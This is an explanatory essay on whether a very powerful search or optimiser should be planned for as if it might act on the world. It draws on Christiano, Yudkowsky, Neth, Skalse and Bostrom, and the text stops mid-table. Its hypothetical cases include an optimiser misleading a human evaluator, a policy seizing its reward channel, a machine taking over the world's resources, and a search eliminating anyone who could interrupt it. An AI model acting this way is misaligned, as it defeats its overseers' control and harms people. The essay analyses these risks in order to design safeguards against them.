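# Planning for a search that maximises f(x) very well: the conservative assumption that it may act on the world

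## What it means to ask a powerful search for the highest f(x)

In mathematics and computing, optimisation means picking the best item from a set of candidates according to a rule that scores them. People usually write x for a candidate and f(x) for its score, so "maximise f(x)" means "find the candidate with the highest score". Airlines use optimisation to schedule crews, engineers use it to shape wings, and developers use it to train nearly every modern AI system.

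Someone usually reads, builds or runs the x that a search returns, and it then affects people, machines and later events. The *conservative assumption* is a rule for planning around a very powerful search. A designer who follows it assumes that the search will use any existing way of reaching a high score, including acting on the world outside the computation. Some AI safety researchers regard this as ordinary prudence, while others think it misdescribes what searches are or is too demanding to follow.

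### Candidates, scores and searches

*Limits of Optimization* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2023) defines optimising as choosing, from a set M of candidates ranked by a rule f, an x such that f(x) ≥ f(m) for every m in M. This means no other candidate beats x. In the paper's definition, f puts the candidates in a strict order, which rules out ties. Ties matter a good deal, though, and they can occur in practice because f usually assigns numbers, and two candidates can get the same number.

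The definition doesn't say how to find x. A *search* is any process that looks for a candidate with a high score. The crudest method is brute force: score every candidate and keep the best. This soon becomes infeasible. If each candidate is a string of n binary digits, there are 2^n of them, which at n = 300 is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Better searches score only a tiny part of the set. Many start from one candidate and improve it step by step, which is how programmers train neural networks. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that planning programs also search, since they go through possible plans and pick those that do well on some objective. A trained network might even learn to run such a search internally.

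A *maximiser* is a search that returns an x whose score is at or near the highest possible. The word implies nothing more. People also use "optimiser" for a system that steers the world towards some state, which is a much stronger description.

### Three things that people call "the objective"

Suppose a delivery firm has 150 parcels to take to collection points around a town, and it asks a solver for the plan with the highest score. A plan earns one point for each parcel that arrives on time and loses one point for each kilometre the vans drive. A program scores every plan the solver proposes, and an operator reads the plan and copies the program's score into a ledger. The solver then returns the plan with the highest figure in the ledger.

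Plan A is simply a good plan. All 150 parcels arrive on time, the vans drive 60 kilometres, and the score is 90.

Plan B benefits from a rounding error. The program rounds each leg of a route down to a whole kilometre, and most of Plan B's legs fall just short of the next one. The program therefore counts only 30 of the 95 kilometres the vans drive, and prints a score of 120.

Plan C is a poor plan, worth 60, but its notes field contains a sentence that reads like a correction from head office, and the operator who reads it enters 130.

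Plans D and E match Plan A in parcels and kilometres, so both score 90. Plan D keeps the vans on the ring road, while Plan E sends them down the only street to the hospital at the hour when ambulances need it most.

| Plan | Exact value of f | Program's output | Figure in the ledger | Effect in the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 | Ordinary deliveries |
| B | 55 | 120 | 120 | Much needless driving |
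| C | 60 | 60 | 130 | A misled operator, poor deliveries |
| D | 90 | 90 | 90 | Vans stay on the ring road |
| E | 90 | 90 | 90 | Vans block the way to the hospital |

Which plan is best by "the objective"? That depends on what the word refers to.

f(x) can refer to the mathematical function, which pairs each plan with a number, as addition pairs 2 and 3 with 5. Plan C is worth 60 under this function, and no bug, bribe or power cut can change that. A search that maximised this function would return A, D or E.

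It can also refer to the *evaluator*, the program, instrument or person that works out f(x) in practice. An evaluator is physical and can be wrong. A search that maximised the program's output would return Plan B. The firm's search uses the ledger, which comes one step after the program, so it returns Plan C.

Or the word can refer to what the user wanted, which nobody wrote down as a number but which here is something like "parcels on time and no harm to the town". Plans A and D satisfy it and Plan E does not, though f gives all three the same score. Hubinger and colleagues use the term *outer alignment problem* for the task of closing the gap between the objective that programmers specify and the goal they intend. Carissimo and Korecki treat the same gap as one of the basic limits of optimisation. A second limit they describe is that f scores only a model of the town. If the firm's map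 is ten years old, the search still returns a winner, but that plan is the best one for the town as it was ten years ago.

### Exploits, world routes and free choice

Plans B and C both beat an honest plan, but in different ways. Plan B is an *evaluator exploit*: an x that scores high because of a flaw in the evaluator, with no effect outside it. The program would print 120 even in a locked room with nobody watching. Plan C wins through a *world route*, a way for x to be selected because of its effects on people, machines or events outside the evaluator. It depends on the operator, who is not part of the scoring program, and it loses if the operator never reads the notes.

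The boundary depends on the set-up. If the firm had no program and the operator judged each plan by eye, the operator would be the evaluator, and a misleading sentence in the notes would be closer to Plan B's trick. The sentence would still leave the operator with a false belief that they might act on later. The distinction is therefore less sharp with human evaluators than with programs.

Finding Plan C takes no cunning. A brute-force search that tried every possible text in the notes field and kept the plan with the highest ledger figure would find it. In a world route, the plan's effect on the world is part of the reason the search returned that x rather than another. Every plan that the firm carries out affects the town, but that alone doesn't make it a world route. If the vans follow Plan A for a month, for example, other drivers may avoid those roads, and the travel times in the firm's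 model go out of date. Carissimo and Korecki describe a loop of this general kind, in which acting on the result of an optimisation changes what the model describes. Plan A is still not a world route, because the search did not choose it for that effect.

Plans A, D and E tie, so something other than the objective has to decide between them. The search's freedom to pick among outputs that score equally well is its *free choice*. Many more than three plans can tie. If ten of the stops could each go to either of two vans without changing the distance or the timing, 2^10, or 1,024, plans would share the top score. With thirty such stops, there would be more than a billion. The search has still more freedom if the firm accepts any plan within a point or two of the best.

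The free choice is often harmless. The solver returns the first of the tied plans it found, or picks one at random, so whether the hospital street is safe is a matter of luck. But we can't tell from the score how the search broke the tie.

### The assumption in two strengths

The conservative assumption has a weaker and a stronger form, and conflating them causes much confusion in the debate.

Under the weaker form, planners assume only that the search takes whatever route leads to the highest score. In the delivery firm, this means planning for Plan C. If the manager removes the notes field so that the operator never sees it, the highest remaining score is Plan B's 120, and the manager should plan for that. If a programmer then fixes the rounding, the highest score is 90, and there is nothing left to guard against under the weaker form.

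The stronger form adds that, among options that score equally, the search may pick the one that is worst for us. The manager who has closed off Plans B and C must now plan for Plan E.

Let s(x) be the figure that decides the choice, which in the example is the one in the ledger, and let S be the set of candidates with the highest s(x). Let u(x) be how good x is for the people who have to live with it. Under the weaker form, the designer plans for some x in S, and under the stronger form, for the x in S with the lowest u(x). Fixing the evaluator and cutting off world routes brings s(x) closer to f(x) but doesn't reduce the spread of u(x) within S. That spread shrinks only if f accounts for more of what people care about, or if something other than the search makes the final choice.

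The stronger form may rest only on not knowing how the search uses its freedom, rather than on a belief that the search is hostile. In *How to safely use an optimizer*, Fischer imagines a "powerful but untrustworthy" system of this sort, whose outputs score very well but may also have been chosen for some other, dangerous purpose.

### A rule for planning, not a forecast

In either form, the conservative assumption is about which arrangements the firm should be willing to run. It doesn't predict what a search will do. A prediction about the delivery solver would be a probability, perhaps that one run in a thousand ends with a misled operator, or that none ever does.

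A traveller may leave for the airport an hour early even without expecting a traffic jam, because missing the flight is much worse than spending an extra hour in the departure hall. Likewise, the firm's manager may think it very unlikely that the solver would ever find Plan C and still remove the notes field, because doing so takes almost no effort and nobody can list in advance every sentence that would mislead an operator.

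The distinction between the forecast and the rule affects what counts as an objection to each. A thousand runs that all end in Plan A are strong evidence against the forecast that this solver misleads operators. How much they count against the rule also depends on how bad the next run could be and how much the precaution would require giving up. The rule can therefore be sound even if the forecast is poor. If the only sure protection against Plan E were to stop delivering parcels, a sensible manager might well accept some risk of Plan E, so the rule can also be unsound when the forecast is fair. The fact that a careful designer plans for Plan C is also no evidence that solvers tend to produce it.

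### The machine that had to prove the Riemann hypothesis

The worry that a powerful search may act on the world is much older than present AI systems. In its best-known illustration, someone sets a very capable machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture in pure mathematics that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The machine's computers are too slow, so it takes over other computers, and then the materials and energy to build more, until nothing is left for anyone else.

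The story is usually attributed to Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, but the evidence is thin. The 2003 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* reports that Minsky "once suggested" it, in a version where the program takes over the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. In *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", or matter arranged for computing, and humanity dies in the process. The entry says that the idea "possibly" originated with Minsky, in slightly different words. Drexler (2018), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, recalled that Minsky chaired his doctoral committee and that they discussed AI safety around 1990. This makes it plausible that Minsky was talking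 about such things early on, but it doesn't show that he came up with this example. Since these are all later reports and none is a text by Minsky, one can safely say only that the story is attributed to him.

The example is striking because the task is a *formal problem*, meaning that its statement fixes the answer whatever happens in the world. Seizing the world's computers cannot make a faulty proof valid; it can only help the machine find a valid proof that it would otherwise have missed. The story therefore assumes, though its short versions do not say so, that the machine can act while it is still searching and that its earlier actions affect its later ones. The delivery solver returns one plan and stops, so it has no use for extra computers that arrive afterwards. One of the main disagreements is over whether real systems are more like the machine in the story or the solver.

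### Christiano's Opt box

Arguments about "a powerful search" tend to get confused because each person pictures a different machine. In *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems do what their users intend), offers a model simple enough to prevent this. He supposes a magic box called Opt that takes a program U, which scores strings of n binary digits, and returns the string with the highest score. Opt needs only n times as much computation as running U once.

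The box is magic because it needs so little computation. For 300-bit strings, Opt finds the maximum with the computation needed for 300 evaluations, while brute force takes 2^300 evaluations. A commenter objected that this was impossible because finding the maximum takes about 2^n evaluations in the worst case, and Christiano agreed. He assumes the box exists for the sake of argument and has no design for one.

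He then shows that turning the box into a dangerous AI would take only two calls to Opt. The designer first collects data from many sensors, including a "reward channel", a signal that registers how well things are going by the designer's standards. The first call to Opt finds a program M that predicts these data well. The second finds a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high reward when it interacts with M. The designer then runs the policy.

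Neither call needs a rounding error or a gullible operator. A policy's score is the reward it collects inside M, which a computer could calculate without any contact with the outside world. But M is a model of the world, including people, machines and the reward channel. The second call therefore selects a policy for its predicted effects on them, so the designer has built in a route to acting on the world. Christiano expects that with a long time horizon and a reward channel that is hard to tamper with, the system may competently acquire influence in order to secure its reward. A summary in the comments describes a more direct failure, in which the system tries to seize the reward channel.

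Opt is purely a maximiser, so the weaker form of the conservative assumption is true of it by definition, but the stronger form is not. For programs that involve chance, Christiano suggests picturing a box that returns a *random* policy from among those close to the best, so the choice is not malicious. The two-call design is still dangerous, because maximising the score can lead to a bad outcome even if the box does not break ties maliciously.

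Christiano uses the two-call design as a benchmark. He asks how to use Opt to build an AI that is just as capable and almost as efficient, but that puts its influence at its users' disposal and stays responsive to their instructions. Ideally the proportional overhead would shrink towards zero as the models grow more complex, and at worst it should be a constant factor. This requirement rules out some otherwise attractive methods. *Iterated amplification*, his own earlier proposal, trains a sequence of agents in which each helps to oversee the next. With Opt, that could require a new call for every agent, while the benchmark needs only two in total.

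Christiano studies a box that cannot exist partly because it is easier to reason about than a neural network. The box always finds the maximum, so there is no question of whether training got stuck halfway. Given a policy, one can also call Opt to look for an input on which that policy behaves in a particular way, including badly. A commenter noted that Opt cannot search for a policy whose *worst* case is good, because that would mean using Opt inside the function given to Opt. Christiano's other reason is that if no safe design exists even with such a box, a proof of that would show what a solution has to look like in harder cases, and whether such proofs could ever be strong enough to guide action or persuade a sceptic.

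Christiano calls the resemblance to modern machine learning "vague". Real training improves a system in many small steps, and the designer can use each version to help judge the next, which the all-at-once box does not allow. He thinks it reasonably likely that this makes real systems easier to align, so a proof that Opt cannot be aligned would be only slightly bad news. In a slower version of the problem, brute force replaces the magic and the benchmark takes the full 2^n time. People could actually build such a system, though it would be uselessly slow, and a safe rival to it should be easier to find. But if researchers could not match even that, Christiano writes, he would feel relatively pessimistic about aligning machine learning at all.

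## The case for assuming the search will use any route it has

Opt uses any route to a high score because Christiano defines it that way. Real searches aren't defined that way, so people who want designers to plan as if a search will use any route it has must argue for that assumption. Some of their arguments are about what strong searches tend to return, and others are about how to plan without knowing that.

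### How selection makes rare flaws common

Suppose one possible output in a billion gets a very high score through a world route, as Plan C did with its misleading note, and all the others score lower on their merits. An output picked at random will almost certainly not use the world route, but a search scores many outputs and keeps the best. If it tries N outputs at random, the chance that at least one uses the world route is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is one in a billion.

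| Random tries | Chance that the search returns a world-route output |
|---|---|
| One million | 0.1% |
| One billion | 63% |
| One trillion | Practically 100% |

The set of outputs is the same in every row, and only the number of tries differs. This makes the system hard to check by sampling. A tester who looks at a million random outputs will probably see nothing wrong. If N random checks turn up no bad output, the tester can be 95% confident only that bad outputs make up less than about 3/N of the total. Showing in this way that a search of a trillion outputs has less than a 5% chance of hitting a bad one would take about 60 trillion checks.

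Strong selection magnifies small errors in the objective too. Suppose a search draws numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 and returns the one farthest from 0.49. After ten draws, it returns the largest number about 59% of the time and the smallest about 41% of the time. If someone mistypes 0.49 as 0.51, the two percentages swap, which a casual user might not notice. After a million draws, the search almost always returns a number very close to 1 with 0.49 and very close to 0 with 0.51.

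None of this requires hostility. A comment under *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a post by Ben Pace about securing AI systems, reports that the mathematician Scott Garrabrant sees this amplifying effect as a core idea, possibly the core idea, behind the security-minded approach to AI. On that account, the trouble comes from searches that reach strange, extreme states and find loopholes, whether or not anyone or anything intends harm.

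The arithmetic depends on p being above zero, though. If no output can win by acting on the world, a trillion tries will not find one that does. The arithmetic also assumes that the search can detect that such an output scores higher. In the delivery firm, an operator would have to read the notes on every plan the search tries, or the search would need some way to predict how operators react. So the calculation shows how strongly a powerful search exploits a route that exists and is detectable, but it isn't evidence that there is one.

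### When every score is a little wrong

A more ordinary flaw is that the evaluator gets every score slightly wrong. Suppose each score is the sum of an output's true value and an independent error, and both follow Gaussian distributions with the same variance. When an output scores far above average, error then accounts for half of the excess on average, however hard one searches. If the standard deviation of true value is 1, the best of a thousand random outputs scores about 4.6 above average, of which about 2.3 is true value. The best of a million scores about 6.9 above average, of which about 3.4 is true value.

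This result is fairly reassuring because a stronger search increases the winner's true value as well as the error in its score, so it is still worth having. A better evaluator reduces the error's share. If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the true value's, error accounts for only about 1% of the winner's excess.

But this reassurance depends on the errors being Gaussian, which makes very large ones extremely rare. If the chance of an error larger than t is instead 1/t³, for any t above 1, the distribution has a *heavy tail*, meaning that huge errors are uncommon but far more likely than under a Gaussian. The variance of this error is 0.75, lower than that of the Gaussian error. Yet for the best of a million outputs, more than 100 points of the score typically come from error, and the true value is only about 0.04 above average.

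| Random tries | Winner's true value, Gaussian error | Winner's true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 2.3 | About 0.4 |
| One million | 3.4 | About 0.04 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the stronger search therefore returns the worse output. The case for planning around extremes is strongest where a few errors can be enormous, as is often true when a search can act on the world. The rounding error behind Plan B can hide less than one kilometre per leg of the route, but if a note can persuade an operator to enter 130, it might also persuade them to enter 13,000. The firm could limit this by rejecting any figure above 150, since there are only 150 parcels, although Plan C's 130 would still get through.

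These examples all use random sampling, but hardly any useful search does. One output in a billion is about as rare as one particular setting of 30 switches, since 2^30 is a little over a billion. If the score provides no information until all 30 are right, a search with nothing else to go on can't do much better than guess. If each correct switch raises the score a little, a search that flips one switch at a time finds the setting in 30 tries. A different search might start from an ordinary delivery plan, make small improvements until it can find no more, and never come near a strange plan. The chance that a real search returns a bad output could therefore be much higher or much lower than its rarity under random sampling suggests.

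### When the score leaves something out

An evaluator can also measure the wrong thing with perfect accuracy. A *proxy* is a simplified stand-in for what people care about, as test scores are for education. The standard model of what happens when a search maximises a proxy comes from a 2020 paper by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth restates their model, criticises its main condition and proposes a repair.

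In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a state of the world is a list of features, such as happiness and beauty, each with a lowest possible level. True value depends on all the features, while the proxy depends on only some and rises with each of those. Every feature takes resources, and resources are limited. They prove that a search which maximises the proxy pushes every feature the proxy leaves out to its lowest level.

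To prove this, suppose the proxy were at its maximum while some feature it doesn't count was still above its lowest level. Lowering that feature slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources. Using those resources to increase a feature the proxy does count would raise the proxy, so it can't have been at its maximum.

Neth's example has two features, x and y, and a true value of x + y. Neither feature can go below 0, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. The best state has both at about 3.32, for a true value of about 6.64. A search that maximises x alone pushes y down to 0 and x up to about 4.25, so the true value is also about 4.25. This search lowers the true value if both features started at 3, where the true value is 6, but raises it slightly if both started at 2, where it is 4.

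To show that the outcome is bad when the uncounted features fall to their minimum, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition they call Compactness. Roughly, it requires that, with the available resources, nobody can trade one feature for another without limit while keeping true value above a given level. They show that if this holds and some uncounted feature can fall far enough, maximising a proxy pushes true value below any level we choose.

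Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the result depends heavily on the proviso. Compactness holds in the two-feature example, yet the search that starts with both features at 2 improves matters because y cannot fall below 0. The condition is too strong because it excludes every measure of true value that has a floor. There may well be a limit to how bad things can get, and a proxy can still lead people astray in such a world. For instance, squeezing x + y into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve preserves the ranking of states, and the search goes wrong in the same way, but Compactness fails.

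Neth's repair is the best reply to this criticism. It replaces Compactness with two simpler conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that in the best possible states at least one uncounted feature is above its lowest level, so a search that maximises the proxy misses those states. *Actual Balance* requires more. Some uncounted feature must be above its lowest level today, and any state in which it falls to that level must be worse than today's. If this holds, the search eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. The example satisfies Actual Balance when both features start at 3 but not when they start at 2, and the search does harm only in the first case. Neth finds the condition plausible because the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded. For example, a university department that publishes papers of some significance would do worse if it maximised its publication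 count and let significance fall to nothing.

The repaired argument gives a designer good reason to worry about what a proxy leaves out, but it's about the long run and doesn't show how soon the harm begins. Neth accepts that proxies may be fine for people who don't optimise too hard. For example, a government could stop pursuing a target once things got worse, if it could tell that they were getting worse and why.

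The model also assumes part of what is in dispute. Its search changes the state of the world directly, so it can't show that a search which only returns an x would act on the world. In the model, the uncounted features fall because they compete with the counted ones for resources. If the delivery firm's vans had to drive two extra kilometres to avoid the hospital street, the model would predict that a maximiser sends them down it, but it makes no prediction about Plans D and E, which tie.

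### Borrowing from computer security

People in computer security have thought longest about intelligent searches for flaws. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, illustrates their habit of mind with SmartWater, a liquid that carries an identifier linked to its owner. The makers expected people to paint it on their own valuables to prove ownership. Schneier thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and then calling the police. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies the dangers of advanced AI. Its *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* argues that writers on AI safety too often ask how a solution will work when they should ask how it will fail.

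Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, points out in *AI safety mindset* (2017) that a bridge engineer needs only one design that stands up, whereas a cryptographer needs a design that survives every attack an opponent could think of. A thousand failed attacks make such a design more credible but don't prove that the next attack will fail. Cryptographers therefore assume that a new scheme is broken until it has survived a long and determined attack.

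He illustrates this with a machine that performs a dangerous action only if someone enters a 20-character password. The builder proves mathematically that the program can reply only "Yep" or "Nope", and puts the machine in a fortress. A cryptographer gets the password anyway by timing the replies. The program checks the guess one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with a correct first letter takes slightly longer to fail. If the password used only the 26 letters, there would be about 2 × 10^28 possibilities, but an attacker who can find one letter at a time needs at most 520 different guesses, each repeated often enough to average out random delays. The proof was correct, but it covered only the content of the replies and not their timing. A designer who considers only the mathematical function f and forgets the physical evaluator makes the same kind of mistake.

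Yudkowsky also thinks that people search half-heartedly for flaws in their own proposals. He recalls that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that the goal of compressing sensory data better would motivate an AI to do science and create art. Both would improve compression somewhat, but the AI would do far better by building devices that encrypt endless streams of zeros and then reveal the key. The data look like noise until the key arrives, and then they can be compressed to almost nothing. Schmidhuber valued art and science, and may not have looked very hard for something that would score higher.

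In a talk that the Future of Life Institute published in April 2017, Nate Soares of MIRI explained why he expected similar trouble from AI. A clever attacker could find a dozen small flaws in a program, none of which matters in ordinary use, and chain them together. Soares argued that a powerful search can reach equally odd combinations without being an attacker, because an objective often has its highest value in extreme cases. He gave the example of a box much like Opt, and said he knew how to cause a catastrophe with it but not how to do any good with it in the real world.

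Soares called trying to outsmart arbitrarily intelligent adversaries "a losing game", and Yudkowsky advises designers never to create such an adversary. Yudkowsky distinguishes security that keeps out a little brother, security that keeps out major governments, and security that would stop a superintelligence from getting what it wants. He considers the last unobtainable, and adds that we would hardly know if we had it. The main protection should be an AI that does not want to harm us or defeat our other precautions, with bunkers and shielding only as a fallback in case that fails.

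Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment and other subjects, published *Omnipotence test for AI safety* in 2016. The article proposes that designers imagine their AI suddenly knowing every fact and being able to bring about any outcome it chose. If the result would be bad, they should treat that as a bug, even if they are confident that the AI will never have such power. The article compares this to a rocket program that crashes when four planets line up. NASA would fix the program without checking when the planets will next line up, because the crash shows that it handles some general case wrongly. *AI safety mindset* applies the same reasoning to searches, arguing that nobody should run a search that would hurt us if it succeeded, even if they expect it to find nothing.

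This Omni Test, as Yudkowsky calls it, is more demanding than the conservative assumption in one respect. Under the conservative assumption, the manager of the delivery firm only has to remove the notes field, which closes the route to Plan C. Under the Omni Test, the manager must also ask what the solver would do if the field came back. It would return Plan C again, because it still returns whichever plan gets the highest figure in the ledger. To pass this part of the test, the firm would have to stop selecting plans by a figure that a misled operator can change. However, Arbital limits the test to agents "meant to act in the rich real world", so a program that only solves equations may fall outside it.

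A commenter on the Arbital article predicted that enormous gaps in power between the parts of a system would probably not arise unnoticed, and so doubted that designers need to prepare for them. Yudkowsky's side replied with a rule for planning, which was that a well-designed system should detect such a gap and shut itself down safely.

One weakness in the comparison with security is that the mathematics of training a network does not study the locks as a burglar does. Whether a search behaves like a burglar depends on what its designers built. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replies to Pace that we can simply avoid building powerful adversarial optimisers. Yudkowsky also wants to avoid building them, so he and Shah disagree mainly about how hard that is and how much a designer should rely on having succeeded.

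Another option is to fix problems as they appear. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* quotes a debate in which the AI researcher Yann LeCun remarked that only rather incompetent designers would leave themselves no way to add new terms to the objective when bad behaviour came to light. Pace answers that this works for ordinary faults but not if a powerful adversary is already inside the system by the time anyone notices. LeCun's approach looks adequate for a solver that returns one plan a day to a human operator, but it becomes risky when the first serious failure could prevent the repair. Soares compared that situation to a space probe, whose software engineers can fix remotely only if its antenna, its receiver and the code that installs fixes all still work.

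### Small costs and large losses

Suppose we give up c to take a precaution that removes a chance p of losing L. On average the precaution saves p × L, so it is worth taking whenever p is greater than c/L.

Suppose that removing the notes field at the delivery firm takes £50 of a programmer's time, and that a misled operator would cost the firm £20,000. Then c/L is 1 in 400, so for a single run of the solver, the manager should remove the field if the chance of a misled operator is above 0.25%. If the solver runs 300 times a year for five years, the same £50 protects 1,500 runs, and removing the field is worthwhile if the chance per run is above about 1 in 600,000. A manager who has watched 1,000 faultless runs can't rule out a chance that small.

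The same formula can also show that a precaution isn't worth taking. If the only sure protection were to stop delivering, at a cost of £500,000, c/L would be 25. No probability is greater than 1, so this precaution could never be worth its cost.

Critics may still object that the rule justifies any precaution once the loss is big enough. If a catastrophe would cost a trillion pounds, a £1 million precaution pays for itself whenever it removes a chance greater than one in a million. Nobody can reliably tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance when the event has never happened. If L is the end of humanity and somebody counts that as an infinite loss, even the smallest chance seems to justify any expense.

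One answer is that only the *reduction* in risk counts. If a precaution lowers the chance of the loss from p to q, it saves (p − q) × L, so it saves nothing if q equals p, however large L is. Many precautions just move the problem. In Pace's post, prison guards start watching the inmates at work in office block 17, so the inmates work well there and dig their tunnel in block 18. Similarly, when the delivery firm removes the notes field, its solver returns Plan B, which the rounding error favours. The £50 would therefore buy much less protection against bad plans in general than the manager may think.

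Another answer is that a precaution may carry a risk of the same catastrophe. Suppose a careful developer delays a system to make it safer, which cuts the chance of disaster by 1 in 1,000, but the delay lets a careless competitor get ahead, which adds 2 in 1,000. The precaution has then made disaster more likely. Since L appears on both sides, raising it only makes the precaution look worse. Shah raises a version of this point in his reply to Pace. He agrees that a safety method should ideally work even if AI improves much faster than expected, but he thinks such methods would take a lot more time and effort. He writes that whether we have that time is an empirical question, and that it might even be better to have advanced AI sooner if it would reduce other risks to humanity.

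Precautions also compete for the same money and attention. A team that can carry out only three of its twenty ideas has to pick the ones that reduce the risk most for the money and attention they take, and knowing that L is huge doesn't help it choose. For these reasons, an alarming story is a reason to act only if it comes with a precaution that would lower the total risk.

The argument is weakest when the precaution requires a large sacrifice and nobody can estimate the risk. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* is a post about artificial superintelligence and failures that nobody can undo. One commenter thought it showed only that AI safety *could* be an extremely hard problem, not that it *is* one. That possibility may be enough to justify a £50 precaution, but a developer who is asked to give up most of a system's usefulness can fairly demand stronger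 evidence.

### Planning for the worst case

Designers might estimate the chance better if they could see what a search does internally, but with trained AI systems they mostly can't. Soares illustrated the problem with human evolution. Natural selection in effect trained our ancestors only to spread their genes, yet it produced humans who care about love, justice and good food, many of whom use birth control. Soares concluded that developers who train a system as a black box should expect its goal to match theirs closely in training and diverge sharply in some new situations.

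Ignorance alone doesn't show that a search is dangerous, though. Suppose 1,024 delivery plans tie for the top score and one of them blocks the hospital street. The chance of getting that plan is about 0.1% if the solver breaks ties at random, and 100% if it picks the plan that is worst for the town. A manager who doesn't know how the solver breaks ties has no grounds for assuming either figure.

Christiano looks for designs that make the estimate unnecessary. In *My research methodology*, he calls an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives its developers and resists correction. Most ways of preventing this depend on facts that nobody knows well, such as what neural networks learn, how they behave in new situations and how they change as they grow. Christiano wants a training method that works however those facts turn out. If anyone can tell a plausible story in which a method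 leads to egregious misalignment, he does not count the method as a solution, even if the story is unlikely.

The logic resembles a guarantee in computer science that a sorting program will finish within a certain time on any list. Because the guarantee covers even the worst list, nobody has to predict which lists users will bring. Similarly, if the delivery firm rewrote its objective so that every top-scoring plan kept the hospital street clear, it would no longer matter how the solver broke ties.

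A machine that does nothing would pass a test of safety alone. Christiano excludes this by asking for *competitive* methods, which developers could use without falling far behind those who ignore the problem. He admits that the worst-case test is much stricter, and that a method that fails it may still work perfectly well in practice. Failing shows only that the method's safety depends on some fact, which researchers might be able to check.

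The method still requires some forecasting, because somebody has to decide which scenarios are plausible. For example, the solver might mislead an operator through the notes field, or use the computer's wiring as a radio transmitter to contact an accomplice. A designer may find that no useful system passes if every scenario that physics permits is counted, but counting only familiar failures means trusting experience again. The method helps when the probabilities are guesswork, because it replaces a hard question about exact probabilities with a somewhat easier one about what could happen at all.

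### Why the assumption seems obvious

Many people find the conservative assumption convincing before they hear any of these arguments, partly because old stories have prepared them for it. In a passage that Neth quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares a system that maximises an incomplete objective to the tales of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which people get exactly what they asked for. The words "powerful" and "maximise" also make the assumption more convincing, because they misleadingly suggest an ambitious person who will do anything to succeed.

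Stories about genies granting wishes are poor evidence about searches, because people remember and retell the ones that go wrong and rarely tell any that go well. If someone finds the assumption obvious because they have absorbed the point about extremes, that feeling is not a further reason for the assumption, since it comes from the same argument.

Experienced security engineers have more reason to trust their instincts, since they have seen attackers break designs that looked safe. But those attackers were human, and a search resembles a human attacker only in some ways. Intuition also depends on the example. Most people would expect a genie to exploit a careless wish, but would be astonished if a pocket calculator took over a power station to finish a long division. To judge which of the two a powerful search resembles, we have to look at how it selects its answer.

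## The view that solving a formal problem gives no reason to act on the world

Some AI safety researchers think that even a very powerful search would gain nothing by acting on the world if it is solving a formal problem, because the problem already determines the answer. A pocket calculator doing long division, for example, would gain nothing by taking over a power station.

Suppose the delivery firm has three large vans, two small vans and four drivers. A large van earns £300 a day and a small one earns £200. If the firm sends out a large vans and b small ones, it earns 3a + 2b hundred pounds, where a is at most 3, b is at most 2 and a + b is at most 4. This is a *linear program*, a problem of maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. The best answer is three large vans and one small one, which earn £1,100. No other choice earns more, because doubling the limit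 on drivers gives 2a + 2b ≤ 8, and adding a ≤ 3 gives 3a + 2b ≤ 11.

No event in the world can change that proof. A fourth large van would let the firm earn £1,200, but that is the answer to a different problem. A solver that gained control of a van factory would still score 11 on the problem it was given. A solver a million times faster would return the same three large vans and one small one sooner, and its extra speed would bring it no closer to doing anything other than solving linear programs.

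### Solving and steering

The word "optimiser" makes this easy to miss because it has two meanings, which Joar Skalse distinguishes in *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019). It can mean a system that solves an optimisation problem, as a linear-program solver does, or one that pushes its environment towards some state, as people do. Skalse calls these optimizer_1 and optimizer_2, but "solving" and "steering" are easier to remember.

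A linear-program solver solves problems without steering its environment. If someone wired the van solver to a heater, so that its output switched the heater on and off, the room would get warmer or colder, but there would be no reason to expect it to settle at any particular temperature. Skalse notes that someone would have to connect the two in a rather creative way to make the solver push its environment in a definite direction.

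A *tabular reinforcement learner* steers its environment without solving a formal problem. It keeps a table with one number for each pair of situation and action, and adjusts the numbers according to the rewards it receives. Suppose it controls a room's heater and gets a reward of 1 whenever the room goes from cold to warm. Each time it tries an action, it moves the number for that action in that situation halfway towards the reward. The number for "cold room, heater on" goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, while the number for "cold room, heater off" stays at 0. The learner takes the action with the higher number, so it soon turns the heater on whenever the room is cold, including when someone has cooled it by opening a window.

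The learner never compares plans or looks ahead. Picking the higher of two numbers could be called a very small optimisation, but the learner would steer the room just as well if the table stored only the name of the better action.

### Bostrom's search that manages itself

The distinction matters because a well-known argument seems to depend on ignoring it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers software that only looks for solutions to the problems users give it. He argues that if its methods are sophisticated enough, the software may manage its own search. It might begin by planning where to look first, which methods and data to try, and how to use its computing power. It would pick a plan by some internal standard, such as a good enough chance of finding a solution in the time allowed. While looking for such a plan, it might find one that starts with acquiring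 more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it.

Suppose the software has 24 hours to find an answer that is equally likely to be anywhere in a list that takes 60 hours to search. Suppose also that there is a one in ten chance that somebody switches the machine off before the search starts.

| Plan for the search | Chance of an answer in time |
|---|---|
| Go through the list in order | 36% |
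| Rule out half the list first, then go through the rest | 72% |
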